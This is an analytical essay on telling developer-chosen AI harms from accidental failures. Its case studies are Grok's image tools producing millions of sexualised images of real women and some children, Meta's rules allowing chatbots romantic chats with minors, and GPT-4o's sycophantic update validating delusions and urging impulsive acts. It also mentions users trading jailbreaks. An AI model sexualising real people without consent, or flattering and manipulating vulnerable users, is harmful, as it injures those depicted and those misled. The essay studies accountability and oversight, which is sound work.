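# Overseeing AI harms that developers choose, as opposed to accidental failures

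## What AI safety checks assume about developers

AI oversight means finding, preventing and answering for the harm that AI systems do. Most of it deals with accidents, such as a chatbot giving wrong medical advice or a model leaking private data. In these cases, the company that built the system wants to fix the fault. But some harms happen when a product behaves the way its developer chose.

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a colleague to two image generators and asks each for a version without her clothes, and both produce it. The first generator has a filter against such requests, but it missed this one. The second has no filter because its developer considered one and decided against it. The colleague suffers the same exposure either way, and she cannot tell from the picture whether the developer tried to prevent it. Using AI to remove or alter clothing in an image of a real person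 is called nudification. It produces one form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning intimate images of an identifiable adult made or shared without consent.

The first picture is an accidental failure, meaning harmful behaviour that the developer did not want and would remove if it could. The second is a chosen harm if the developer intended such pictures or went ahead knowing they would follow. This condition is needed because a developer who never thought about nudification may also ship a generator without a filter.

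Both situations occur in practice. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) lists guardrails that block explicit requests among the existing defences. It also cites an estimate that websites offering to nudify photographs of real people receive over 40 million unique visitors a month. Those sites produce such images by design, so no filter has failed. General-purpose products are harder to classify, and companies and their critics may disagree about what the developer chose, as they do over the image tools of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Mai and colleagues consider it an open technical question whether a given model is intended to produce abuse imagery or merely capable of it.

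### Safeguards, system prompts and permissive modes

A safeguard is a measure that stops or limits harmful output. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, describes several, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users do with it, and restricting risky abilities to vetted customers. Image products can add filters, age checks and limits on editing photographs of real people.

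Developers can put a safeguard in the system prompt, the standing instructions they give a model before the user says anything. Shah and colleagues say that adding an instruction there is the simplest way to make a model refuse something, although further training on examples of refusal works better. A developer can rewrite the system prompt without retraining the model, and can use it to make the model more permissive or more restrictive.

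As Shah and colleagues point out, a model that refused every request would be harmless but useless, so each developer has to decide what to block. Some set more than one limit. A permissive mode is a setting or product tier that deliberately allows content or conduct that the developer blocks by default or that most competitors block. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, mention a related arrangement, in which a developer gives only certain customers access to systems with fewer guardrails. A permissive mode is a decision about safeguards that may or may not lead to harm, and much of what it allows, such as erotic fiction for adults, can be lawful.

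### Four tools of oversight

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers evaluate their own models, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release. Shah and colleagues describe how to test for misuse. Testers first check whether a model without safeguards has a dangerous ability. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, and a red team (people who attack the system on purpose) tries to get past them, sometimes with full knowledge of how they work. Outsiders can test a public product without permission, but they need the developer's help to get a version without safeguards or a description of the safeguards.

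Testing for some harms also requires legal permission. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether real or AI-generated. Mai and colleagues found no exemption in US law that would let approved organisations test whether an AI system can produce it. England and Wales enacted such an exemption in 2026, but it is not yet in operation.

An audit is an examination of a system or company against a stated standard by someone other than its makers. The term also covers internal reviews in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to verify what the companies building the most capable systems claim about safety and security, and to compare those companies' systems and practices with their own stated policies, regulation and industry practice. Both tasks require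 access to private company information, including model internals, governance records and interviews with staff. Developers now grant this access mostly through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public.

Product liability law lets a person injured by a product claim compensation from the company that made or sold it. The injured person starts the case, usually after the harm, and a court decides it. The developer doesn't have to volunteer anything, but most of the evidence about why a product was designed as it was is in the developer's own files, and the claimant has to obtain it through court procedure. Liability also influences companies that nobody has yet sued, because it changes what harm is likely to cost them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups liability with insurance among the "negative" incentives that determine who bears the cost of harm,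 and assesses that AI developers currently bear only part of that cost.

An incident report records a harmful event so that regulators, other companies or the public can act on it. Companies file some of these reports, and journalists and researchers collect others in databases. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers, which commits them to track serious incidents and report them to the EU AI Office. US law puts a narrower duty on online platforms, which must report child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, once they become aware of it. Both arrangements rely on the company's own staff to notice the event and recognise it as reportable.

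### Failure measured against the developer's wishes

People have to classify harms before they can test for them or report them, and several widely used classifications group harms by whose intentions the AI system has frustrated. Shah and colleagues name four areas of risk, which they illustrate with severe harm but mean to apply to AI harms in general. The second image generator, which has no filter, doesn't fit easily into any of the four.

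*Misuse* comes closest. It occurs when a user intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, "against the intent of the developer". The person who uploaded the colleague's photograph meets the first half of that definition, but not the second if the developer wanted the product to fulfil such requests. If the developer merely expected them and went ahead, the answer depends on how broadly "intent" is defined, and the law distinguishes several degrees of it. Terms of service also complicate the question, because a company can forbid nudification in writing and still sell a product that performs it on request.

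*Misalignment* means that the AI system knowingly causes harm, again against the developer's intent. In their longer definition, Shah and colleagues trace such harm to reasons inside the system or its training "that the system designers would not endorse". A generator that undresses people because its designers accept this is not misaligned in this sense.

*Mistakes* are cases where the system did not know that its output would lead to consequences "that the developer did not intend". The definition excludes both harm that the developer intended and harm that the user asked for, so the uploaded photograph falls outside it for both reasons.

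*Structural risks* are harms that no human or AI intends and that changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. A single company could have prevented the second picture by installing a filter. The category fits better if competition is pushing a whole industry to drop its filters, because Shah and colleagues name incentives and culture as the drivers of structural risk.

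The gap exists because Shah and colleagues group risks by the countermeasures a developer would take against them, and a developer planning its own defences has little reason to list its own product decisions as a threat. They also state that the four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive".

Other schemes divide risks similarly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places non-consensual intimate imagery under malicious use. It defines misuse as actors deliberately using AI to cause harm. This definition does not mention the developer's wishes and could in principle include a developer who intended the harm. It defines malfunctions as cases where systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways", whereas the unfiltered generator behaves as its maker expected. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to cover intentional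 misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security and emergent social phenomena such as addiction to AI. *Astra* (2026), a framework for assessing AI risk, attributes failures intrinsic to a design to the "AI System" and intentional harm, such as deepfakes, to the "End User". That scheme would attribute a missing filter to the software and leave out the people who specified it.

The AI Risk Repository (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, defines intentional risk broadly enough to include harm that developers choose. The database, maintained at MIT and the University of Queensland, lists 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks in its March 2026 version. It classifies them by cause, recording which entity brought the risk about, whether it did so intentionally, and whether this happened before or after deployment. A risk is "intentional" when it is an expected outcome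 of pursuing a goal, which includes harm that a developer foresaw while pursuing something else, such as revenue.

Slattery and colleagues use one entity label, "Human", for poor choices of training data, "intentional malicious design" and improper use, so a developer who leaves out a filter and a user who exploits the omission receive the same code. Intentional human action makes up 2% of the entries before deployment and 18% after it. The 2% is the closer match to harm that developers choose, though it could also include outsiders who tamper with training data. The 18% could mix malicious users with developers who loosen the restrictions on a product already on sale. Both percentages reflect how often earlier frameworks mention a risk, not how often the harm occurs.

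These categories are in active use. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the repository's 24 kinds of risk. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest for severity, and its definition lists malicious people, misaligned systems and system failure as the possible causes of mass harm. The experts nonetheless assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI, governments and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility partly as causal influence, meaning who allows the harm to happen by failing to act. A developer can therefore be responsible for harm through an omission, even though that list of causes doesn't include omissions separately.

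*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) does classify harms by what the developer chose. It sorts society-scale harms by whether a unified group is accountable for the technology and, if so, whether its members expected a major impact on society, expected a substantial risk, or intended harm to anyone. Harm is "worse than expected" if the creators expected benefits and caused damage by mistake. It falls under "willful indifference" if they foresaw the damage and allowed it as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. If they meant to do harm, it is "criminal weaponization", or "state weaponization" if they acted for a government. Chosen harm, as defined above, spans the last three types. *TASRA* also counts harms to individuals once these are sufficiently widespread.

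### Three kinds of cooperation

The four tools rely, to different degrees, on the developer disclosing honestly, wanting to fix what testers find, and sharing the testers' definition of harm.

Auditors and outside evaluators depend most on honest disclosure by developers. Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lower levels, which include the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments based on private information.

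Safety testing leads to changes because developers want to fix the problems it finds. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the British and American government institutes identified safety issues, which the developers then addressed. Shah and colleagues include this step in their method, in which the company strengthens its safeguards if its testers manage to cause simulated harm. Neither account assumes developers are selfless. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a product can ship on time, and they propose independent audits partly to counter this pressure. Cutting corners on safety in this way is different from selling the harmful output. Liability assumes less goodwill than the other tools, because having to pay damages can give a company a reason to change that it lacked before.

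A shared definition of harm determines what counts as a finding. If an auditor checks a product only against its developer's policy, and that policy permits nudification, the product passes. Employees who regard the resulting picture as ordinary output see no failure to report as an incident. The alternative is an outside standard, set by law or by independent researchers. Brundage and colleagues include regulation among the standards an audit can use, and they stress that auditing depends on having meaningful standards. Legal definitions still need translating into something a tester can measure. For instance, NCII must depict a real, identifiable person, but Mai and colleagues found that existing guidance does not specify how closely a generated picture must resemble someone before that person counts as identifiable.

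## Grok's image tools, a case of disputed design choices

Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of Grok, in 2023. Anyone on X, the social network that xAI bought in March 2025, can tag the @grok account in a post and get a public reply. Around New Year 2026, that account posted millions of sexualised pictures, many of them made from photographs of real women and some from photographs of children. xAI blames users who broke its rules. Virginia and Oregon have sued, arguing that the company deliberately left out safeguards. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 and later renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. Most of the evidence predates the new name and uses the old one.

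### The launch, the warning and the flood

Grok could edit pictures on X before it had a "spicy" mode. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that from December 2024 paying subscribers could tag Grok and ask it to change an image. Grok posted the result as a public reply. People now suing xAI say that users soon asked it to remove women's clothes. In June 2025 a post on X drew attention to such edits and received more than 27 million views, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* in the Washington Post.

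On 4 August 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, which makes pictures from text and turns pictures into short videos. "Spicy" was one of four options for animating a picture, and an xAI employee had announced before the launch that it "can do nudity". On 5 August a journalist at The Verge reported that the tool had given her topless videos of Taylor Swift, although she had not asked for nudity. The tool was free to everyone by 7 August.

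A week later 15 consumer, privacy and children's groups asked state and federal authorities to investigate. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), reports that on 11 August the spicy option worked on pictures that Grok had generated, which could look like particular people, but not on real photographs that users uploaded. The groups warned that xAI could lift the restriction on uploaded photographs "at any moment" and release large numbers of non-consensual fakes. They also objected to the age check on phones, which asked for a birth year with 2000 already filled in.

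In December 2025 xAI opened image generation and editing on X to every account holder. This differed slightly from what the groups had predicted, because users on X didn't need spicy mode to undress a stranger in an image. A user could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and the picture would appear under the original post. Fortune (2026) places the escalation in late December, when Grok apparently began granting large numbers of requests to alter other people's images.

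On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from the Grok account in the nine days before the post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting with it. Baltimore, which has also sued, treats the post as an advertisement for the feature. The timing fits that view, but access had widened the same month and the trend was already growing, so these figures can't show how much of the surge Musk caused.

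### Counting the images

The most quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* sets out its results. Conger and colleagues made a separate count for the New York Times. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), produced for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, analysed a sample that mostly predates the surge.

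| Who counted | Images examined | What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random 20,000 of about 4.6 million, 29 December to 8 January | People in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in sexual fluids | 12,995 images (65%), or about 3 million in total; 101 appeared to show children, or about 23,000 in total |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted from 31 December to 8 January |
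| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, and people who looked 18 or younger | 53% in minimal attire; 2% looked 18 or younger |

All three used AI models to sort the images. The Center used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, according to Red Hot Cyber. Bouchaud used a Google model and confirmed the main proportions by examining 100 images, and Conger and colleagues checked a selection by hand. Musk had sued the Center in 2023 over earlier research on X, so the two were already opponents, but the newspaper's count supports the Center's finding that the images numbered in the millions.

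The Center's sample is large enough that sampling error hardly affects the figure of 3 million. The estimate for children is based on 101 pictures, and sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Any mistakes the model made in judging age would widen that range.

Definitions matter more, because none of the three counts measured consent. A picture that a woman requested of herself in a swimsuit could be among the 3 million. The figure therefore estimates sexualised images, not NCII. Bouchaud analysed 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, which included ordinary questions as well as image requests. The analysis suggests that people often used Grok on others, since 95% of the posts were replies and, in nearly all of those, someone else had written the original post. The three counts also leave out images made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

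AI Forensics later noted that the young people counted in Bouchaud's 2% were not necessarily in minimal attire. When Bouchaud reviewed the images by hand, 30 showed young women or girls in minimal attire, and some of the children Grok depicted appeared to be under five. Bouchaud did not claim that the results held beyond the images collected.

### Payment, then limits on real photographs

On 8 January X restricted image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Other users received a message inviting them to subscribe "to unlock these features", according to the City of Baltimore's complaint in *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026). Non-subscribers could still edit images elsewhere, including on Grok's own app and website. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users made 22% of the Grok account's images before the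 change and virtually all of them afterwards.

On 14 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X also said it would block the generation of such images on its platform wherever they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

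These measures had some effect. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. That measurement dates from around the time of the announcement, so the paywall or unannounced changes may explain part of the fall. A group of 35 attorneys general also accepted that the volume appeared to have dropped but demanded proof that the safeguards would last, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026).

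The limits were looser outside X. xAI said it would block such images in the Grok app in places where they were illegal, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make them in the app. AI Forensics could still produce sexualised images of individuals with Grok on 20 January.

### The company's account

xAI maintains that this material has always been against its rules. Its acceptable use policy, in force since January 2025, forbids pornographic depictions of a person's likeness and the sexualisation of children. X's rules forbid sharing intimate images made without consent. In November 2026 the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or AI-generated, and said that neither this nor explicit images of real people made without their consent had any place on X or in Grok. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised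 images* (2026) carries the statement.

The company holds the people who make such images responsible. It says it acts against the accounts of users who try to break its safeguards, notifies the police, and tests and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". It wants offenders prosecuted and has sued several users. It described the restriction to paying subscribers as a way to stop anonymous abuse of the tool. Musk said in January that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" of prompts may sometimes cause something unexpected, and that the company then fixes the bug immediately. He also said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok.

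This describes an accidental failure as defined earlier, in which a safeguard existed and determined people got past it. But the evidence from the first days of the flood doesn't fit that description well. AI Forensics found that Grok complied with simple, direct requests, so users did not have to circumvent anything. Circumvention probably explains more of what happened later. Virginia itself alleges that users openly traded jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a safeguard) and that the company was slow to respond.

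Musk's denial, that he knew of no naked images of children, is also narrower than the accusation. Bouchaud reported children in swimwear and transparent clothing, and the Center's definition of a sexualised image did not require nudity. Both sets of findings could be correct even if Musk's denial is true.

Some of the supposed admissions are weak evidence, because a chatbot's answer doesn't reliably show what its developer knew. Early in January the Grok account posted that there had been "lapses in safeguards", which Baltimore cites as a confession by the company. Grok also produced an apology for an image of two young girls, but Ars Technica pointed out in *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) that a user had prompted the chatbot to write it and that xAI had made no statement of its own.

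Baltimore also says the company promised that spicy mode does not accept photographs of real people. Its complaint cites a website that is not at xAI's usual address, and the citation doesn't show that xAI runs the site. The two published use policies are better evidence of what the company promised.

### The decision to allow nudity

Nobody disputes that xAI chose to allow some nudity, since it built, named and publicly released spicy mode. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reported that when SpaceX later sought to sell shares on the stock market, it told investors that the mode was among features "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved" outputs. Musk said that Grok would show "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" in the United States when the adult setting was switched on.

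xAI also published Grok's system prompt. A copy that a user saved in December 2025, pre63 (2025), in *Safety Instructions*, places no restrictions on fictional sexual content about adults, even with dark or violent themes.

Former employees told Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI had originally asked staff to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output, so that the chatbot would not learn to make it. By summer 2025 the instruction had changed, and one person working on the image generator was told that labelling AI-generated nudes was fine. Some of these sources were anonymous, and neither xAI nor Musk answered the newspaper's detailed questions.

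Virginia alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to win users for a "lagging product". xAI's decision to offer Spicy mode, a permissive mode, doesn't by itself show that the company accepted the undressing of real people.

### The decision to allow edits of real people's photographs

xAI clearly decided to let users edit other people's photographs on X. Whether it also decided to let them undress those people is disputed. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, who renewed the groups' complaint on 5 January, wrote that the images resulted from "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at the company. Winters (2026), in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, contrasted the open feature on X with the earlier app, which had put some obstacles in the way of using real photographs. The August limit on uploads suggests that xAI already saw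 real photographs as a separate risk. By mid-January it had also introduced a technical block on X, so some restriction was feasible.

Critics often cite two lines of Grok's system prompt, one telling it to "assume good intent" and another saying that the words "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. Virginia quotes both, and a later Ars Technica article, *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, reports that they appear in the safety rules on xAI's public GitHub page. The same rules prohibited help with creating CSAM, including fictional depictions, when the user's intent was clear, and told Grok to resist jailbreaks. The wording therefore supports the claim that xAI wanted Grok to give users the benefit of the doubt, but not the claim that xAI wanted it to produce CSAM.

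It may matter more that the prompt's list of prohibited activities omits intimate images of real adults made without their consent, though it covers hacking, forged documents, illegal drugs and several kinds of weapon. xAI's use policy for users forbade pornographic likenesses, but the company left that rule out of its highest-priority instructions to Grok. However, image tools can have separate filters, and the prompt alone cannot show that xAI had none.

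The strongest evidence that the company foresaw the problem comes from inside it. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The person working on the image generator had often seen requests to undress someone since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. If these accounts are accurate, people at the company knew months before it opened editing to everyone that users were making these requests and that Grok usually complied. But the accounts are the recollections of a few former staff, and the 90% figure is one person's impression. In its risk reports to the European Union, X had separately acknowledged that generative AI was a significant source of risk.

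The size of xAI's safety team is weaker evidence. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that the team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. But its job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so its size indicates something about the company's general priorities but little about who was checking the image tools. A small group of senior leaders oversaw other parts of safety, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

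### The decision to keep the tool running

xAI's knowledge is easiest to establish for January. The August letter is imperfect proof that the company had been warned, because the groups addressed it to prosecutors and regulators, not to xAI. But by 3 January Musk was publicly warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, so he knew that some might be trying. Editing stayed open to everyone on X for five more days, and to subscribers until the new limits in mid-January. At the Center's estimated average of about 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would have posted well over a million in those five days.

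xAI and its critics explain the paywall differently. Baltimore alleges that it turned a widely abused feature into a premium product. The company's explanation is plausible as far as it goes, since a paying customer is easier to identify than an anonymous one. But the paywall changed who could ask for an image, and the company did not announce a block on the images themselves for another six days. It also showed that xAI could switch the function off for a whole class of users at once, which makes it harder to argue that the delay was purely technical.

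xAI gained from the attention. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, and Musk celebrated its place in the app rankings. Neither fact proves that xAI kept image editing available for the attention. Company messages from the first two weeks of January could show whether managers considered switching it off and why they didn't.

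The later limits were also a decision about which images to keep allowing. Blocking some pictures only where they are illegal makes the restriction depend on the user's location rather than the consent of the person pictured. In the same share-offering document, SpaceX warned investors that spicy mode and a similar voice mode could lead to "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", as Gizmodo reported. The warning shows that by then the company foresaw this kind of harm from a mode it was still offering, though it is not a confession about January, because companies have to disclose such risks.

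## Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and accident

A company can foresee a harm without wanting it, and it can take a risk without being sure that anyone will suffer. Lawyers grade these states of mind because punishment and damages often depend on them. The most influential American scale comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes introduced in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its four degrees are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, which Antill (2022) describes as dominant in American criminal law.

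### The legal definitions

Under the Code, a person causes a result *purposely* if causing it is their "conscious object", and *knowingly* if they are aware that it is "practically certain" to follow from what they do. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* illustrates the difference with a children's rights advocate who blows up a factory that relies on child labour. She would prefer not to injure the night guard but is practically certain that the explosion will kill him, so she kills him knowingly, though not purposely.

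Someone acts *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable risk", and *negligently* if they should be aware of such a risk but are not. In both cases, the lapse must be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Causing harm that even a reasonable person would not have foreseen does not count as negligent.

Tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries, defines intent more broadly. CALI, a publisher of legal textbooks, reproduces the definition from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of that field. A person intends a consequence if they act with the purpose of producing it, or if they know that it is "substantially certain to result". The *Model Penal Code* uses "intentionally" to mean only "purposely". The bomber intended the guard's death in the Restatement's sense but not in the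 Code's. A company's claim that it never intended a harm may likewise be true under the Code's definition but false under the Restatement's.

| Degree | Legal test | A developer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious object is to cause the harm | A company sells an app for undressing people in photographs |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that the harm will follow | A company learns that a feature harms people and keeps it because it is profitable |
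| Recklessness | The person is aware of a substantial, unjustifiable risk and disregards it | A company suspects that people will abuse a feature and releases it without a safeguard or a test |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | Nobody at the company considers a kind of abuse that any competent team would have expected |
| Accident | A reasonable person would not have foreseen the harm | A model has a fault that careful testing did not reveal |

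Chosen harm, as defined earlier, covers both purpose and knowledge, like the Restatement's definition of intent. Negligence and pure accident are accidental failures, provided the developer would remove the fault if it could. Recklessness falls between chosen harm and accidental failure, because a reckless developer has chosen to take a risk without being sure that harm will result.

A missing safeguard can therefore involve different degrees of culpability, depending on why it is missing. If nobody thought of it, the developer was at most negligent. If an employee raised the danger and managers chose not to check, they were probably reckless. The Code also treats someone who is aware of a "high probability" that a fact exists as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. A developer who strongly suspects that users are uploading photographs of colleagues cannot plead ignorance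 just because it never checked. The rule applies only to existing facts, so knowledge of a future result still requires practical certainty.

Practical certainty is easy to reach when a product has a huge number of users. In spring 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A fault that harmed one in a million would harm 500 people a week, and OpenAI could be practically certain of this without knowing who they were. That certainty alone doesn't make the harm chosen, because a model that makes a rare mistake is not working as its developer decided. But the same calculation applies to behaviour that the developer has approved.

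### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News republished the article as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document, more than 200 pages long, defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behavior when building and training the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

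Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which it said prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. It removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A document of that length can contain mistakes, and the approvals don't prove that every approver read every example. The standards also stated that acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". But the drafters prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable while allowing other remarks about a child's attractiveness. Someone had evidently considered what to allow and what to prohibit, which makes a simple oversight less likely.

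Whether the decision was knowing or reckless depends on what counts as the harm. The *Model Penal Code* distinguishes the nature of a person's conduct from its results. If the harm is the romantic conversation itself, the standards expressly permitted it, so the people who wrote them knew what they were allowing. If the harm is lasting psychological injury to a child, the standards don't show that anyone was practically certain of it, and recklessness is a better description. Nothing in the standards suggests that Meta aimed to injure children.

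Some Meta staff warned about romantic and sexual uses of its chatbots, according to internal messages that became public in January 2026. New Mexico's attorney general obtained the messages for a lawsuit against Meta, and DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) carries Reuters' account of them. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to creating romantic AI characters under 18 for adult users. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become the main use of AI companions among teenagers. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that could switch the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

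Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking". It pointed out that, in the same documents, Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating romantic characters under 18. His reported position was more restrictive than some headlines implied. Even so, the messages suggest that people with authority over the product heard the objections and went ahead with fewer restrictions than safety staff wanted. That is evidence of recklessness about injury to teenagers, though Meta's opponent in court selected the messages.

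### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures and adjusts the model to score higher. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

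Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks did not test for it. The company considered delaying the update because of the testers' unease, but decided to launch it based on the trial results, a decision it later called wrong.

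On this account, OpenAI did not cause the harm purposely or knowingly. Its published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, and a feeling that something is off is far from practical certainty. Whether the company was reckless or merely negligent depends on how specific the warnings were. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, was sympathetic, noting that odd models are common and that it can be very hard to identify what is wrong with one.

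The New York Times found signs of a clearer warning. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled them when trials showed that users kept coming back. Overruling those concerns moves the case towards recklessness. The investigation itself, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), also reports that in March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people describing incredible conversations with the chatbot. The emails were an early symptom, but the leaders could not tell from them what was wrong with the model.

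OpenAI reacted quickly once the update was public. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the effect, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. This supports treating the update as an accidental failure, because OpenAI removed the fault once it recognised the problem.

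The rollback may not have solved the wider problem, because the March emails came before the update. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the New York Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. One of the three was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing the update.

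His parents are suing OpenAI. They first alleged reckless indifference, but in October 2025 they alleged intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported. Their lawyers' *News Alert* (2025) says that OpenAI twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards to increase engagement. OpenAI declined to discuss the specifics and said that it continuously refines its systems to protect users better, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. If the family proves the allegation, it will have shown a deliberate decision about a safeguard, which the sycophancy case lacks. It would still need evidence of what the decision-makers expected to happen.

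### When an accident becomes a choice

A harm can start as an accident and become a choice. Once a developer discovers a fault and leaves it in place, each further day of operation reflects a decision made with knowledge it lacked at launch. This notice argument applies most clearly to products that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer generates every new output and can stop. But a company that has released a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies.

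Criminal law is cautious about punishing people for failing to act. The *Model Penal Code* does so only where the law defining the offence says that an omission is enough, or where the law otherwise imposes a duty to act. A developer that keeps a service running is arguably acting, so this limit is less of an obstacle. The Code's rule on possession also suggests a way to allow for repair time. Possession counts as an act if the person has been aware of their control over the thing for long enough "to have been able to terminate" it. By analogy, an accident becomes a choice once the developer knows of the harm, can stop it and has had enough time to do so. OpenAI acted within days, so the harm from its update probably never became a choice. For the same reason, the launch of Grok's image editing on X should be judged separately from xAI's decision to keep it running in January 2026.

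Some known faults have no complete cure. Developers know that chatbots state falsehoods, but they don't know how to eliminate the problem. They could always switch the chatbot off, so under a strict version of the notice argument, every known fault would count as a chosen harm. The Code's definition of recklessness avoids this result for risks because it covers only unjustifiable ones. A chatbot's usefulness may justify some wrong answers, but it can't justify leaving a dangerous behaviour in place when a new line in the system prompt would stop it. Notice therefore matters most when a remedy is easy to apply and the developer doesn't use it.

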